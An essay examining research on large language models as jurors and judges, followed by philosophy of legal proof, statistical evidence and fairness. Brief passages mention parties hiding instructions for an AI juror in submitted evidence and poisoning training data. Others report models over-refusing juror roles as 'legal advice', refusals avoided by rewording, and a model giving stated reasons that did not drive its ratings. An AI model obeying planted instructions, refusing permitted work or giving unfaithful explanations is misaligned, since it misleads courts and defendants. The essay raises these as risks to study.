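Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial afterwards, noticed that models gave confidence scores of around 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If 0.55 means 55% sure of guilt, the verdict should be not guilty, since 55% is well below proof beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who treats 55% as borderline seems to be using something like the civil standard. Researchers could test this by gradually strengthening the evidence and recording the point at which each model convicts. Kotzen also doubted that a system that predicts the next word has any beliefs about what happened, which reasonable doubt seems to require, but this is much harder to test.

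Eisha Jain, a law professor, objected that the models had argued like lawyers. She said real jurors draw on their own lives and might ask how they would have behaved at 15. She also doubted that an AI jury would ever consider jury nullification. In UNC School of Law's later summary, she calls the idea "absolutely dystopian". Kennedy also opposes AI jurors in criminal cases, but he pointed out that most defendants accept a plea bargain and never get a trial, so for them the alternative to an AI jury may be no jury.

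### Predicting individual jurors

A much larger experiment tested whether models could predict how particular people would react to a piece of evidence. For *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) recruited about 1,200 Americans eligible for federal jury service. The sample resembled the eligible population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person read about a robbery trial with two defendants, George and William. George had confessed but did not testify. Participants rated how much more likely George's confession made them to find William guilty, from 0 (not more likely at all) to 10 (100% more likely).

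Each participant saw one of four versions of George's confession. George named William, implicated him indirectly, referred to "the other person", or named someone whose name the court had replaced with a blank. The versions come from a line of Supreme Court cases, beginning with *Bruton v. United States* (1968), about when one defendant's confession is so damaging to a co-defendant that jurors shouldn't hear it.

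In 2025 the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education of each participant, and asked what rating such a person would give. They compared each answer with the participant's own rating.

| | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |
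| Human baseline | 2.03 | 0 |

The absolute error is the average distance between the model's rating and the person's. The signed error keeps the direction, so ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. GPT-4.1's ratings often differed from people's, but about equally in both directions. Gemini tended to rate the confession as more damaging than people did, and Claude rated it as much less damaging.

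The human baseline is the average distance between a participant's rating and the group's average rating, not a measure of how well people predict each other's ratings. Someone who ignored the profiles and guessed the group average every time would therefore have been off by 2.03 points on average. All three models did worse, which is a bad result for companies that sell predictions about individual jurors.

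Harrington and Stillwell also conclude that even GPT-4.1 is less consistent than real jurors, but the baseline doesn't show this. Suppose we used one randomly chosen participant to predict another. Both would differ from the average in their own ways, so the gap between them would usually be larger than 2.03. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average gap is √2 times as large:

√2 × 2.03 ≈ 2.87.

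By this standard, GPT-4.1's error of 2.52 was smaller than the typical difference between two jurors, Gemini's was about equal to it, and only Claude's was clearly larger. A good forecaster should have an error below 2.03, but a model that only has to resemble a juror can have a larger one.

Most of Claude's error came from the two versions of the confession that contained a blank or "the other person". Claude's average ratings for these were about 2, while people's were around 6. When George named William or implicated him indirectly, Claude's averages were between 5.2 and 5.9 for every level of education, close to the human averages. Most people presumably worked out that the other robber was the other man on trial. GPT-4.1's explanations included this inference, whereas Claude's often stressed that George hadn't named anyone.

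Claude's answer was badly wrong as a prediction of human jurors. But American judges normally tell jurors to use a confession like this only against the person who made it, because the other defendant can't cross-examine him. A juror who followed that instruction strictly would give William a rating near 0. Claude's 2 is arguably closer to the rating the law calls for than the human 6, though Claude gave a different reason for it. An AI can therefore score low on imitating jurors and still make a better decision than they do.

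### Training a better imitator

Harrington and Stillwell then tried to reduce the errors by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on their participants' answers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. The fine-tuned model's ratings were statistically consistent with the human ratings for several questions, and the researchers report an average error of 0.31 points.

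The 0.31 figure isn't comparable to the 2.03 baseline. People with the same profile often gave very different ratings, so no model could get within a third of a point of each person on average. The figure probably measures the distance from group averages, which are much easier to match. The training examples used average or most common answers. The researchers also had too little data to set some aside for a proper test, so the model may have done well partly by repeating answers it had already seen. They plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and test it again.

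The approach is promising for lawyers who want to know how local people will react to a confession. It is less attractive for deciding guilt, because a model trained on these answers would also learn to count George's confession against William when the law forbids it.

### Models agree too much

People with similar backgrounds disagree about evidence, but the models reproduced little of this disagreement. When George named William, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 Black participants, all 33 whose education ended with high school, and all 64 who earned between $50,000 and $75,000. Harrington and Stillwell think the model treated identity as a rule that determined the answer. A simpler explanation is that it gave almost everyone a 9 and the profiles made little difference. Under either explanation, a panel of these simulated jurors would have little to deliberate about.

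Claude's explanations sometimes hid this uniformity. In six cases it justified a rating of 2 with a phrase such as "as someone with higher education". But its simulated jurors without degrees also averaged about 2 in the same scenarios, so education can't explain the rating. This is a problem for Hodgson's suggestion that an AI jury could write out its route to a verdict for an appeal court to check, because a judge who read only one of those explanations couldn't tell that the stated reason made no difference.

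A study with more models found the same lack of variety. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models from six companies with 500 people on questions of reasonableness, which juries often have to judge in civil cases. For example, a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no rule sets the number of minutes. The 25 questions had numerical answers, such as how late a building project can reasonably be or how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Half of the people gave the reasonable amount and half gave the ideal amount. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

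The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers. People's and models' answers did not differ significantly on building delays or on how many inappropriate comments should lead someone to report a colleague. But the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models clustered around one number. When asked about the landlord's notice, most models answered 24 hours nearly every time. Models also gave systematically higher or lower answers than people on 19 questions, although the difference was very large on only four.

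### Whose views do the models reproduce?

When the models in the reasonableness study disagreed with people, they often favoured the government or companies. These are the middle answers on six of the questions:

| What is a reasonable amount? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
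| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The models may have been repeating existing rules in some of these cases. American law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final deportation order, and many landlords have to give 24 hours' notice. A model that reports the legal limit when asked for a reasonable amount isn't necessarily biased towards the government, but it isn't doing what a juror does, since courts ask jurors what is reasonable when no rule settles the matter.

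Patel and colleagues also compared the pattern of answers across all 25 questions. Every family of models answered slightly more like men than women, white people than others, people aged 45 or over than younger people, and graduates than people with less education. These differences rarely showed up on individual questions. They may reflect who wrote most of the text the models learned from, but the study doesn't test this.

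The confession experiment does not clearly support the same conclusion. Harrington and Stillwell write that some models did worse at simulating poorer, less educated and minority jurors. Claude's largest error for any income group, 3.69, was for people earning under $25,000. But Gemini's error was larger for people earning over $100,000 (3.15) than for the poorest group (2.73), and GPT-4.1 did worse for people with graduate degrees than for any other education group. Of the four ethnic groups compared, Claude was most accurate for Hispanic participants, while Gemini was least accurate for them.

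Their article also gives contradictory figures on stereotyping. In one passage, Gemini's simulated Republicans rate the confession 1.59 points higher than its simulated Democrats do, and in another, 0.17 points lower. Until they explain the discrepancy, the safest conclusion is that the choice of model mattered more than the juror's demographic group.

A third study, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), looked at how a juror's politics interact with the defendant's background. Wu created JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 and checked by a practising lawyer, who flagged 67 for rewriting. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who goes against it, with the same alleged crime and evidence. Twelve invented jurors, ranging from very conservative to very liberal, judge each defendant with and without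 a courtroom statement. Wu had 20 models play the jurors and reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

Each verdict received a severity score from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crimes). Simulated conservatives returned more severe verdicts than simulated liberals. Jurors were also generally more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds suited their politics. To measure this, Wu scored how strongly each defendant's background should appeal to conservatives (negative numbers) or liberals (positive numbers), then multiplied that score by the juror's own political score, so the result is positive when the two match. In most models, the defendant's statement helped significantly more when the match was better, and in no model did it help significantly less.

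The defendant's statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. The changes often hurt the defendant. Fifteen of the 20 models became more severe on average, and in some explanations the models treated an expression of remorse as an admission of guilt. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became 0.55 points less severe, while Qwen3's became 0.59 points more severe. A defendant deciding whether to speak would therefore need to know which model the court was using.

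Wu's claim that these patterns echo the behaviour of human jurors rests on thin evidence. Twelve people judged 25 of the cases. Like the models, they left about 70% of their verdicts unchanged after the statements and became slightly more severe on average. But nearly all were political moderates, so their verdicts couldn't show whether a shared background influences people as it influenced the models.

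JuryBench also provides little evidence of how an AI juror would behave if a court told it to be impartial. Wu gave each model a character to play and told it that the character's background "may affect your decision". The results show that the models could act out a biased juror, but without a role they might be less biased, or biased in some other way. The benchmark can't measure accuracy either, because Wu deliberately made the cases debatable. On average, the most common verdict in a case received only 64.5% of the decisions, and the decisions were unanimous in 3 of the 500 cases.

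### Comparing AI with judges

Some legal questions have a right answer, and studies of judges have used them to test whether a model follows the law. An early example, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), tested GPT-4o on an experiment that other researchers had already run with 31 American federal judges. The judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether the case description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent, giving four versions.

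Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges were more easily swayed by sympathy and followed precedent less closely. Whether this makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on what judges are for. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's view that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome.

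Posner and Saran also note that GPT-4o decided much as law students had in an earlier version of the experiment. They argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. This argument isn't convincing. Judges may depart from precedent because experience has taught them when a rule is unjust, or because they have life tenure and nobody can easily stop them.

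In a more impressive follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. The case concerned a passenger hurt in a road accident while a friend was driving. They varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. Unlike the judges, GPT-5 got the legally correct answer every time.

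GPT-5's perfect score would be strong evidence in its favour if a court wanted a program to apply settled law to agreed facts. But juries have to decide disputed facts, such as whether a driver was speeding when the passenger says he was and another witness says he wasn't. The score doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would do that.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. But the study measured accuracy by closeness to the judges' average sentence, so a model with a perfect score would only have matched that average.

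Surveys that Posner cited in a 2026 lecture suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Future studies may therefore have to compare AI with judges who already use it.

### What the tests leave out

All of the AI jurors worked only from text, even in North Carolina, where the witnesses testified live. This may remove some misleading cues, such as a facial expression that seems to betray a lie, but it also removes useful ones. For example, a transcript may not show that a witness hesitated for ten seconds before identifying the defendant.

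Most of the tests were also far shorter than a trial. JuryBench replaces the defendant's testimony and cross-examination with a speech of around 15 sentences, and the confession experiment used a single short scenario. In a real trial, a lawyer may spend an hour getting a witness to contradict what he told the police, and jurors have to remember the contradiction days later. The North Carolina trial came closer, but it was only one case.

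Small changes of wording can have large effects too. In the spring of 2025, earlier versions of the models often refused to act as jurors because they classed the request as legal advice. Claude refused most of the time. Harrington and Stillwell found that modest changes, such as replacing "juror" with "participant", avoided most refusals. If one word can decide whether a model answers, researchers should test whether similarly minor changes can reverse a verdict, especially since the prosecution and defence in a real trial would fight over the wording of the case file.

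The people who wrote the test cases had no reason to cheat, but parties to a real case would have one. One side could hide instructions to the model in a document it submits as evidence. It could also try thousands of versions of its closing speech on a copy of the model and use the one that worked best. Lawyers already rehearse in front of mock jurors, but they can't practise on the twelve people who will decide the case. Someone could also tamper with a model before the trial. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a speaker's warning that false information planted cheaply on the web can end up in a model's training data and then in its answers.

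Finally, models change faster than researchers can test them. The versions that Harrington and Stillwell used are no longer available through the standard interfaces, so nobody can repeat their experiment exactly. JuryBench includes newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but doesn't test whether they are accurate. GPT-4.1's mistakes in 2025 and GPT-5's successes are both weak evidence of how later models would perform. A court that adopted an AI juror would have to keep using the version that researchers had tested, or pay for new tests every time the company updated it.

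## Would fewer errors make a machine's verdicts more just?

Even if researchers solved these problems and a court knew exactly how often its program returned the wrong verdict, the court couldn't tell from that figure whether the program was more just than a jury. A wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal each count as one error, but most people think it is much worse to imprison an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free.

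### A thousand defendants

Suppose a court tries 1,000 people, 800 of them guilty and 200 innocent. Its juries convict 85% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. A machine would convict 95% of the guilty and 15% of the innocent. These numbers are made up.

| | Jury | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful convictions | 20 | 30 |
| Wrongful acquittals | 120 | 40 |
| Total errors | 140 | 70 |
| Total if each wrongful conviction counts as ten errors | 320 | 340 |

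The machine makes half as many mistakes as the jury (70 rather than 140) but convicts ten more innocent people (30 rather than 20). Lawyers often repeat the maxim of William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English judge, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take his ratio literally by counting each wrongful conviction as ten wrongful acquittals, the jury's weighted total is 20 × 10 + 120 = 320 and the machine's is 30 × 10 + 40 = 340, which makes the machine slightly worse.

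A small reduction in the weight given to wrongful convictions would erase the jury's lead. The two scores are equal if a wrongful conviction is eight times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the machine scores better at any lower weight. Blackstone's ratio of ten has no special authority, and some people think lawyers exaggerate the difference between the two errors. The philosopher Larry Laudan, for example, points out that a violent offender who goes free may attack someone else.

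The result also depends on whom prosecutors bring to court. If 850 of the 1,000 defendants were guilty instead of 800, the machine would do better even at ten to one, by about 268 to 278, because there would be fewer innocent people for it to convict. The same program could therefore make verdicts better or worse depending on how careful a town's prosecutors are.

### How sure should a machine be?

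We can use the same weights to work out how sure a court should be before it convicts. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant is guilty, given the evidence. Convicting an innocent person costs 10 units and acquitting a guilty one costs 1. If the court convicts, the expected cost is 10(1 − *p*), because the defendant is innocent with probability 1 − *p*. If it acquits, the expected cost is *p*. Convicting is the better choice when

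10(1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 10/11, or about 0.91.

If a wrongful conviction is *W* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is *W*/(*W* + 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule, with a weight of 9 giving a threshold of 0.9. Equal weights give 0.5, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of civil trials. A fuller version would also count the benefits of correct verdicts. The weights could vary by crime too, so a court might demand stronger proof of murder than of petty theft, though legal scholars disagree about whether it should.

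With a threshold of 0.91, the court accepts at most a one-in-eleven risk that any single defendant it convicts is innocent. The share of convicted people who are innocent may be much smaller, because most cases may be much stronger than the threshold requires. The threshold also doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. If the evidence made half of the defendants 99% likely to be guilty and the other half 1% likely, the court would convict the first half, acquit the second, and make about as many wrongful convictions as wrongful acquittals.

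According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, convicting when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.5 minimises the total number of errors, however strong or weak the cases are. A program trained to return as many correct verdicts as possible will therefore apply the civil standard to criminal defendants, unless its developer gives wrongful convictions extra weight. The models in the North Carolina mock trial that called themselves undecided at 0.55 may have had a similar problem.

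The invented machine might do better with a higher threshold. If it then convicted 90% of the guilty and 8% of the innocent, it would make 16 wrongful convictions and 80 wrongful acquittals, fewer of each than the jury, and its weighted score would fall from 340 to 240. A researcher who tested only the original threshold would have rejected a machine that could beat the jury, so a fair test should compare the jury with the machine at several thresholds.

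Adjusting the threshold works properly only if the machine's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 95% of the defendants it rates as 95% likely to be guilty really are guilty. Checking this is as difficult as measuring a jury's accuracy, and for the same reason.

Jurors apply a threshold too, but nobody knows what it is, and it probably differs from one juror to the next. A court could publish a machine's threshold and apply it to every defendant. That is an advantage, but someone has to choose the number, perhaps a parliament or a panel of judges. If neither does, an engineer at the company that built the program will set the standard of proof through its default settings.

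Every court that convicts anyone risks convicting innocent people, whether or not it publishes a number. A parliament might still find it embarrassing to set a numerical threshold, since choosing any figure below 100% would mean admitting that the state expects some wrongful convictions. *Against Legal Probabilism*, by Martin Smith, quotes the English lawyer Thomas Starkie, who objected in 1824 that accepting any finite probability as proof meant agreeing that "an innocent man should be sacrificed for the sake of punishing the rest". *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* points out that small differences in the evidence, or in the jurors' psychology, already decide whether a doubt counts as reasonable, and that a sharp numerical cut-off makes this visible.

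Starkie's objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer juries. A better reason, if it holds, is that reasonable doubt is partly a moral experience and not just a number.

### Who bears the mistakes?

A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that errors fall mostly on one group. If all ten of the additional innocent people the machine convicted came from one neighbourhood, it would be harder to defend than if everyone ran the same risk.

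The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, reports that it was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants (65% and 66%). But among defendants who were not arrested again, it had flagged 40% of the Black defendants and 25% of the white ones as likely to be. Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag 31% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones.

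The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both races. Both sides could be right, because a score can be equally reliable for two groups and still have different error rates for each. COMPAS predicts arrests rather than deciding guilt, but the same conflict arises with verdicts.

The invented machine, at its original setting, gives verdicts on two groups of 1,000 defendants. In Group A, 80% are guilty, and in Group B, 50% are. The machine's error rates are the same for both groups.

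| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 800 | 500 |
| Innocent defendants | 200 | 500 |
| Guilty people convicted (95%) | 760 | 475 |
| Innocent people convicted (15%) | 30 | 75 |
| Innocent share of those convicted | 3.8% | 13.6% |

An innocent defendant has the same 15% risk of conviction in either group. But a conviction is much less reliable in Group B, because the machine judges more innocent people and fewer guilty ones there. To make convictions equally reliable without acquitting more of the guilty, the machine would have to convict only 3.75% of the innocent people in Group B. Innocent people in Group A would then be four times as likely to be convicted as those in Group B.

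A court generally can't have both kinds of equality unless the groups have the same rate of guilt or the machine never makes a mistake. Applying the 0.91 threshold to everyone treats equally strong cases alike but usually leaves the groups with different error rates. All of this is true of juries too.

The error rate is what matters to an innocent person about to stand trial. Jorgensen's argument that nobody should face a disproportionate risk of false conviction supports putting it first. A prison governor, or an employer reading a criminal record, has more reason to ask how reliable the conviction is.

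The rate of guilt among defendants also differs from the rate of crime in a group. Group B might have more innocent defendants because the police charge its members on weaker evidence. In that case, the best remedy is to stop bringing weak charges, which no change to the verdict machine can achieve.

*Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial* (Ross, Egler and Bastian, 2023) summarises a debate about whether race-specific rules could make risk programs fairer. One proposal is to use separate thresholds, so that a Black defendant would need a higher score than a white defendant to count as high risk. Another is to use separate "tracks", which give the same information different weight for different groups. The philosophers Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis object that separate thresholds hold white defendants to a harsher standard. They think separate tracks are easier to defend because better predictions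 help the average member of each group, although some individuals do worse.

The difference would matter even more in a criminal trial. With separate thresholds, the court would convict members of one group on weaker proof than it required for the other. Separate tracks could correct for real differences in what the evidence means. For example, a previous arrest is weaker evidence of bad character in a neighbourhood where the police arrest people for very little. But a program that formally takes race into account would be hard to reconcile with equality before the law. Ross and colleagues leave open whether either approach is acceptable overall.

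### When 99% is not enough

The argument so far has assumed that a court should convict whenever guilt is probable enough. A famous puzzle casts doubt on this. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a stadium event attended by 1,000 people, only ten of whom bought tickets. Prosecutors charge one spectator, John, with getting in without paying, and they have no other evidence about him.

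John is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 0.91 threshold, yet it seems wrong to convict him. The same evidence would convict everyone else in the stadium, including ten people who paid. But if a video showed John climbing the fence, most people would be willing to convict him, even if the chance of a mistake were the same.

Real courts share this reluctance. Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* discusses a Massachusetts case in which a bus forced a woman into a parked car in 1941. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company ran a regular line on that street, so the bus was probably one of theirs. That should have been enough under the civil standard, but the state's highest court ruled against her because "mathematical chances" were not sufficient. Ross notes in a separate paper that people other than judges and philosophers react the same way. Psychologists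 have found this in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

On one account, the case against John lacks a causal connection between the evidence and the crime. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) gives the example of a taxi that causes an accident in a town where six out of ten taxis are red. The proportion of red taxis has no suitable causal link to the accident. A witness's report that the taxi looked red does have one, because the taxi's colour would help to explain what the witness saw. The link can also run from the evidence to the accident. If the red taxi company had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party might explain the accident.

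Thomson doesn't object to all statistical evidence. If an employer's workforce is far whiter than the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that statistic and the rejection of a Black applicant. The statistic would then be evidence about the applicant's own case. She finds it harder to say why this causal link is valuable. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on her article, her answer is that the link provides a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict isn't correct merely by luck.

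Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether a verdict is *sensitive*, meaning that the court would probably not have convicted the defendant had he not committed the crime. A conviction based on the video is sensitive, because the video probably wouldn't show John climbing the fence if he had bought a ticket. A conviction based on the ticket figures isn't, because the figures would be the same if John had been one of the ten who paid, and the court would still have convicted him.

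They compare this to a lottery. Someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know that it has lost until she reads the result in a newspaper. She then knows, even if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the paper got it wrong and her ticket won. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number.

Enoch and colleagues care about sensitivity for a practical reason, not because they think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. If a court will convict John because of what everyone else at the stadium did, buying a ticket won't protect him, so he might as well save his money. Convicting people on evidence they can't influence weakens their reason to obey the law. This argument is strongest where many people are breaking the law anyway, and weaker for a potential murderer who knows there will be no crime, and no trial, unless he kills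 someone.

Smith has a different objection. Suppose a witness says that she saw the defendant's bus, but she secretly hates the company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her evidence is not sensitive, yet a court that has no reason to doubt her may reasonably rely on it. Statistics can also be sensitive by accident. In Smith's version of the puzzle, looters carry 99 stolen televisions out of a shop, one customer carries out a television he paid for, and the police catch Joe with one of the hundred. If Joe stole his television and would otherwise have left without one, the evidence against him is sensitive, but it still isn't enough to convict him. A court would also need to know whether Joe was guilty before it could apply the test.

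In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) argue that their account can deal with counterexamples. They also reject Michael Pardo's proposal to replace sensitivity with "safety", roughly the requirement that a verdict could not easily have been wrong.

Smith's own solution is to ask whether the defendant's innocence would need an explanation. If a witness says she saw Joe steal the television and he didn't, there must be some explanation, perhaps that she lied or confused him with someone else. But if the only evidence is that 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen, Joe might be the customer who paid, which would need no further explanation. Smith says that evidence gives *normic support* to guilt when innocence would need more explanation than guilt. He wants courts to require both normic support and a high probability of guilt, since a witness's mistake may need explaining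 and still be quite likely.

This test is easier for a court to use than sensitivity, because it depends only on the evidence in front of the judge or jury. Its main difficulty is with DNA evidence. Police sometimes run a crime-scene sample through a database and find a match with a person whom nothing else connects to the crime. A coincidence may be very unlikely, but it would need no special explanation, so the match alone would fail Smith's test. Yet some American courts have convicted people on little more than this. Smith accepts that one could treat the conflict as a reason to reject his standard. He also doesn't explain why normic support should matter to the law, whereas Enoch and colleagues offer a reason why sensitivity should.

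### The price of refusing statistics

A court that rejects good statistical evidence will make more mistakes, and Enoch and colleagues take this seriously. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. In System A, courts convict only on evidence that meets a philosopher's standard, such as sensitivity. System B ignores such standards but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism.

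The example is persuasive against a court that refuses to hear statistics at all, because statistics can help innocent people. A defendant whose shoes match a footprint would want the jury to know how many people own the same shoes. The example is less persuasive against a court that hears the statistics but won't convict on them alone. As Smith says of his own test, adding a condition to the existing standard never makes a conviction easier to obtain. The direct harm is therefore more wrongful acquittals, not more wrongful convictions.

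Acquitting everyone at the stadium would still free 990 gatecrashers to protect ten people who paid. Under the threshold formula, this makes sense only if convicting an innocent person is at least 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Hardly anyone applies that ratio in ordinary trials, where people accept convictions based on witnesses and confessions that often leave more than a 1% chance of innocence. People who refuse to convict John must therefore care about something besides the number and seriousness of errors.

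### Judging the type or judging the evidence

These theories matter for machine verdicts because two programs with the same accuracy could work in different ways. Suppose the police arrest a man for burglary. A *profile machine* uses his age, income, neighbourhood and past arrests to calculate how often people like him are guilty. An *evidence machine* uses the witness statements, the camera footage and his alibi. Assume that each is right in 95% of its convictions.

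No existing profile tool is nearly that good. COMPAS uses up to 137 pieces of information about each person and is right about 68% of the time. Jorgensen reports that a simple formula using only date of birth and the number of previous convictions did better. But courts already use profiles for other decisions, including sentencing and parole. Dancy writes in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026) that money problems, criminal relatives, parental neglect and experience of domestic violence can all raise a person's risk score.

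The profile machine fails the sensitivity test. If the man had stayed at home on the night of the burglary, his age, income and address would be the same and the machine would still convict him, so it gives him no incentive to stay at home. It also fails Smith's test, because no explanation is needed when an honest man lives in a poor neighbourhood. Thomson's test is less decisive. His address has no obvious causal link to the burglary, but a drug addiction might help to cause one, and on her account the addiction seems to count as evidence about him. This is a weakness in the causal account, since most addicts didn't commit this burglary.

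The evidence machine can pass all three tests. If the man broke the window, that explains why the camera recorded him. If somebody else broke it, the camera would probably have recorded that person, and a mistake would need an explanation such as a faulty clock or a lookalike. The machine may use statistics to judge how reliable the camera or witness is, but this doesn't make the footage statistical evidence. Smith points out that a witness's statement still gives normic support when an expert attaches a probability to it.

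Before approving a program with an overall accuracy of 95%, a court also needs to know what information the program uses and whether its verdict would change if the evidence changed.

### Treating a defendant as an individual

Lawyers sometimes complain that profiles violate a right to be treated as an individual. Jorgensen thinks this complaint is easy to misunderstand, because a profile built from hundreds of details can be far more personal than an ordinary sentencing rule. The problem is that the state imposes a burden on one person because of what similar people did. In her view, the right is a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens, under an arrangement that each person must be able to accept, not just the public on average.

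She concludes that a factor used to predict crime has to meet three conditions:

- **Control:** people must have a real chance to avoid the factor. This rules out race, age and sex, and usually poverty or living in a high-crime neighbourhood.
- **Transparency:** people must be able to find out that the state uses the factor, so that they can avoid it or campaign against it.
- **Burdens:** if some people can't avoid additional risk or hassle, they must themselves get benefits that outweigh it.

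Almost any profile machine for burglary would fail. Jorgensen is more hopeful about financial crime, where the suspects are usually well off and one offence can hurt many victims. Prediction might help decide whose accounts to inspect, for example, because a wealthy trader can cope with the extra scrutiny. Using a profile to convict the trader would be a much bigger step.

Sabera goes further in *Beyond “Fairness”*, arguing that fairness reforms can't rescue predictive punishment because it conflicts with *negative retributivism*, the view that the state may punish people only if they deserve it and no more than they deserve. A prediction about what someone will do can't make him deserve punishment now. This is a strong objection to adding years to a sentence because of a risk score, but it doesn't apply directly to an evidence machine, which is meant to establish what the defendant has already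 done.

Jorgensen leaves aside programs that decide cases on all the evidence. But her argument matters for them too, because such a program can still decide partly by a defendant's profile. Suppose two men stand trial for separate burglaries and a witness identifies each of them. The witness is five times as likely to identify a guilty man as an innocent one. One man belongs to Group A, where 80% of defendants are guilty, and the other to Group B, where 50% are.

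If the machine starts from those group rates, the evidence raises the odds of guilt from 4:1 to 20:1 for the first man and from 1:1 to 5:1 for the second. That makes the first man 95% likely to be guilty and the second 83%. With a threshold of 91%, the machine convicts the first and acquits the second on the same evidence.

Using the group rates makes the machine more accurate, so a developer who cares only about accuracy will want to include them. But the first man then goes to prison because of other people's crimes, which is what Jorgensen objects to. A court could avoid this by making the machine start from the same probability for every defendant, but it would have to accept some more errors. Someone would also have to choose the starting probability, because the presumption of innocence doesn't specify one.

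Removing race from the case file wouldn't be enough, because a program can pick up much of the same information from an address, a school or a job. The court could run each case again with those details changed and see whether the verdict changes, much as JuryBench pairs different defendants with the same evidence. Sometimes the verdict should change, though. If the burglar ran into a particular block of flats, it matters whether the defendant lives there.

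## Can one program do the work of twelve people?

A program that considered only proper evidence would still be a single decision-maker, while a jury has twelve. If twelve people make different mistakes, the ones who are right can outvote the ones who are wrong. A program run twelve times on the same case file would repeat most of its mistakes every time.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group judges better than its members. His theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter must be right more often than not, and Condorcet assumed that all were equally likely to be right. The votes must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and in a large enough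 group it is almost always right.

Suppose eleven people vote (an odd number avoids ties) and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*),

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of eleven. Adding this up for *k* = 6 to 11 gives about 0.92, so a group of people who are right 70% of the time reaches 92%.

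Eleven identical copies of a program that is right 70% of the time stay at 70%, because they all vote the same way. If the eleven voters share one judgement on half of the occasions and vote independently on the other half, the majority is right

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.81

of the time. Adding more voters could never raise this above 85%, since the shared half would stay at 70%.

When copies of an LLM give different answers, taking the most common one removes occasional errors. But if the model tends toward the wrong verdict in a particular case, adding more copies makes that verdict more likely.

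### Jurors aren't independent either

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent just because people cast them in secret. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool them all. If each juror in such a trial had a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of eleven jurors would be right about 25% of the time, and a larger jury would be right even less often.

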